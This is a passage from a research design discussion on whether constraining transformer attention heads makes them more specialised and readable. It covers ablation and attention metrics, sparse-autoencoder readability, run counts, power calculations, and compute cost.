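The loss-matched arm tests whether heads differ just because one model predicts text less well. Measures of a network's structure can correlate strongly with its loss. In *The Entropic Bound for Transformers* (2026), the effective rank of attention (roughly, how many independent patterns it uses) had a correlation of −0.79 with the final loss of trained language models, but only −0.27 with the rank that the theory predicted from the text.

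An experimenter could match the loss by stopping the dense model early or by narrowing its feed-forward blocks. Stopping early would give its heads less time to specialise, which would favour the constrained model. Narrowing the blocks lets training run its full length, though the heads might take over some of the blocks' computation. The narrower model seems the better choice, and saved checkpoints from the dense baseline would provide the early-stopping comparison with almost no extra compute.

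### The added loss and a partial precedent

Training each arm with and without a prediction loss at every layer gives eight combinations. For any outcome $Y$, the effect of separating heads is

$$E_{\text{off}}=Y_{\text{aligned, off}}-Y_{\text{misaligned, off}},\qquad E_{\text{on}}=Y_{\text{aligned, on}}-Y_{\text{misaligned, on}}$$

If $E_{\text{off}}$ is positive, separation works without the added loss. The difference $E_{\text{on}}-E_{\text{off}}$ is the interaction, which measures how much the added loss strengthens or weakens the effect.

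Kerce's two-by-two study, which crossed separate streams with the added loss, used this design on a smaller scale. The added loss also improved the outcome, but less than separating the streams did. Kerce's supervision study had no single-stream models, so it could not make this comparison.

The outcome was the number of directions in which a small edit noticeably changes the decoded words, measured as the effective rank of a matrix. For an intermediate vector $\lambda$, the matrix is

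$$H(\lambda)=\sum_v p_v(\gamma_v-\bar\gamma)(\gamma_v-\bar\gamma)^\top$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ when the model decodes $\lambda$ directly into words, $\gamma_v$ is that token's output vector, and $\bar\gamma$ is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors. A small edit $\delta$ changes the decoded probabilities by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$.

In the actual model, later layers transform the edit before it reaches the output. If they turn $\delta$ into $J\delta$, the relevant matrix is $J^\top HJ$, as *FishBack* (2026) points out, and $H$ alone is exact only at the last layer. A direction that looks unimportant in $H$ could therefore have a large effect after later layers change it. Kerce does connect the measure to behaviour. The cosine between two versions of a concept's direction, which differ because of $H$, predicted how well steering worked at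 each layer, with a threshold near 0.3.

The study is a good precedent for crossing architecture with training loss, but not for testing head specialisation, because it separates streams rather than heads. Its models had equal parameter counts but may have had different losses.

### Outcomes to fix in advance

The researchers would choose three outcomes before training anything. The first two use four tasks in which a head could plausibly attend to a single correct token: finding a pronoun's antecedent, continuing repeated text, matching a closing bracket to its opening bracket, and finding a verb's subject. Each task needs one set of sentences for choosing heads and another for scoring them.

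**Attention.** For each task $t$, the researchers choose the head $h_t$ that most often attends most to the right token. On new sentences, they compare its accuracy on that task with its average accuracy on the other three:

$$S_{\text{att}}=\frac14\sum_t\Big(\text{acc}(h_t,t)-\frac13\sum_{t'\ne t}\text{acc}(h_t,t')\Big)$$

If each chosen head scores 60% on its own task and 15% on the others, the result is 0.45. If one head is the best at every task, the result is 0.

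**Ablation.** The researchers choose heads again, this time by how much replacing a head's output with its output on another text lowers the log-probability of the right answer. On new sentences, they calculate how much of each head's harm falls on its own task:

$$S_{\text{abl}}=\frac14\sum_t\frac{\text{harm}(h_t,t)}{\sum_{t'}\text{harm}(h_t,t')}$$

Negative harms count as zero. If removing the pronoun head does 0.30 harm on pronouns and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 on the other tasks, its share is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A model whose heads write larger outputs would have larger harms on every task but the same shares. A fragile task wouldn't raise the score, because if every head did most of its harm on that task, the four shares would still average 0.25. Shares are unreliable when the total harm is tiny, so a head that does no more harm than random heads in its layer should count as 0.25.

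A coding mistake could easily create a false difference between the arms of this experiment. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed one head-sized slice of the attention block's output. The output map has already mixed the heads by that point, so the program removed part of each head's contribution. The correct method zeroes the slice before the output map. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the methods shared none of their top five heads.

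The same mistake would scramble the results in the dense and misaligned arms but not in the aligned arm, where each slice of the output contains just one head's contribution. A researcher who ran the faulty program on every arm would probably find clear specialists only in the aligned arm and attribute them to the constraint.

Huang's results also support using log-probability instead of accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of a copying task right but none of an arithmetic task, so any further decline on arithmetic could show up only in the log-probability of the right answer.

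Large, repeatable harm from removing a head doesn't show that the head is specialised. Huang chose five heads using one half of the copying examples. Removing each in turn lowered the log-probability on the other half by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But the difference between the harm to copying and the harm to arithmetic was not clearly greater than for random heads ($p=0.078$), and the evidence was weaker in a larger rerun ($p=0.274$). $S_{\text{abl}}$ therefore measures how the harm is distributed across tasks rather than its size. To check for self-repair, researchers would repeat the test with the other heads frozen.

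**Readability.** After training, the researchers would fit SAEs to the heads' outputs in every layer, just before the output map, where each head has its own slice in every arm. Each arm would get the same SAE design, dictionary size, amount of training text and number of tuning attempts. The outcome is $G$, how much more accurate a judge is when given descriptions of dictionary entries rather than equally long descriptions of heads.

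The judge shouldn't know which arm a description comes from. The test should use tasks that weren't used to choose heads or write descriptions. Researchers would then check whether $G$ is smaller in the aligned arm than in the other three, and report the scores for the heads and the dictionary separately.

### How many runs

Each trained model counts as one observation, however many sentences researchers test it on. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one network simulation, which are still one experimental unit. Treating the packets as independent is called pseudoreplication. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise makes the point that 200 test questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds.

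Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.04. With 500 test sentences, sampling error in an accuracy near 50% has a standard deviation of about 0.022, which brings the total to about 0.046 because the variances add. Testing on 50,000 sentences would reduce the total only to about 0.040. Beyond a few hundred test sentences, adding training runs helps far more than adding test data.

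Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a simple rule for the number of runs per arm:

$$n=\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 is a rounded value of $2(1.96+0.84)^2$, which corresponds to a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. With $s=0.04$ and $d=0.05$,

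$$n=\frac{16\times0.0016}{0.0025}=10.24$$

so each arm needs about 11 runs. This is a minimum, because the rule uses a normal approximation. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30, and here 12 runs would be safer. With three outcomes, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0167, which raises the number to about 15. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 would take about twice as many runs per combination as a simple difference of that size.

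The standard deviation of 0.04 is an assumption, and $n$ depends on its square. If the true value were 0.08, each arm would need 41 runs. The assumed value may be too low, since the number of selected heads in Ha and colleagues' video models differed so much between seeds. A pilot can help estimate it, but a standard deviation estimated from five runs has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The pilot should also cover every arm, because the standard deviation may differ between them. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) reports standard deviations of test accuracy from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, with 50 image classifiers trained for each.

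Using the same seeds in every arm might reduce the noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) used the same 30 seeds, fixed before any training, for two kinds of agent in a grid world. A seed can fix the order of the text and the starting weights of all the parts that match across models, though it can't give differently shaped maps identical starting weights. If paired runs are barely correlated, pairing them does little harm.

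A finding of no difference needs its own test, because a large p-value could mean there were too few runs. An equivalence test checks whether the plausible range for the difference lies entirely within limits set in advance, such as ±0.05. With the same assumptions, this also takes about 11 runs per arm if the true difference is zero. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) adds that a run must include every random stage that the compared methods repeat. Here, each run needs its own starting weights, text order and SAEs, because fitting 11 SAEs to a single trained model would measure only how much the SAEs vary.

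### What each result would mean

In this table, "specialised" means that both the attention and the ablation scores are higher, unless a row separates them.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Aligned heads are the most specialised, and $G$ falls because their descriptions predict more | Keeping heads apart reduces the need for decomposition in these models |
| Aligned heads are the most specialised, but $G$ stays the same | The heads have separate jobs but still need decomposition |
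| $G$ falls only because the dictionary's descriptions predict less | The SAE works less well, so there is no saving |
| $G$ falls because head descriptions predict more, but heads are no more specialised | Heads are easier to read for another reason, such as copying simpler content |
| Aligned and misaligned heads are equally specialised, and more so than dense ones | Fewer weights or the block pattern is the cause |
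| Aligned and loss-matched heads are equally specialised, and more so than the baseline's | Weaker prediction may be the cause |
| The added loss makes heads more specialised by the same amount in every arm | The training objective has its own effect, whatever the architecture |
| Aligned heads beat misaligned ones only with the added loss | The effect needs both the constraint and the loss |
| Attention scores rise but ablation scores don't | Heads attend to different tokens, but the model may not depend on them for different jobs |
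| All differences are within ±0.05 | The constraint has no effect large enough to matter here |

The second row seems quite likely, because separating the heads doesn't stop each one from storing many features. Researchers who measured only specialisation would count that result as a success, even though they would need the SAE as much as before.

Because partly random dictionaries come close to trained ones, a fall in $G$ of 0.05 is about the smallest worth interpreting.

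### Cost and larger models

The small experiment is feasible on one graphics card. With an 8,000-token vocabulary, the dense model would have about 23 million parameters. If each of the two million training samples in Kerce and Fox's setup fills its 512 tokens, three passes would cover about three billion tokens. At 30 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for the single card they used, a run would take about four hours. With the added loss, it would take about seven, because the model has to score the whole vocabulary after every layer. Eleven runs of each of the eight combinations would take about three weeks on one card, and 15 runs of each about four. The SAEs might add an hour per model, and the judge's work would be extra.

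The results are much less certain to carry over to large models. Kerce and Fox regard their models as a proof of concept. Larger models have more heads and store more features, and the Pythia results suggest that self-repair changes with size. Any of these differences could change how much separation helps.

The effect on prediction could also change, possibly for the better. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained a different two-stream transformer with up to 1.6 billion parameters. One stream predicts the next token, and the other stores information for later predictions. At the largest size, the model matched the validation loss of a standard transformer trained on 47 billion tokens while using 2.6 times fewer tokens. This is encouraging for two-stream designs, although this model's streams do not keep heads apart. The result also shows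 that a two-stream model can have a lower loss than its baseline, so researchers may need to match losses in either direction.

Repeating the whole design at that scale would take a lot of computation, because one run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 47 billion tokens takes about eight times as much as all 88 small runs together. A more realistic plan is to repeat only the aligned and misaligned arms at two or three intermediate sizes and see whether the difference between them grows or shrinks.

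*Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* (2026) tests whether attention benefits from separate routes for matching tokens and for retrieving their content. It has a similar plan, with five pairs of runs at each of two sizes, and cautions that intervals from so few pairs describe only those seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.04, five unpaired runs per arm could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.08. A smaller effect could go undetected at larger sizes just because there were fewer runs.
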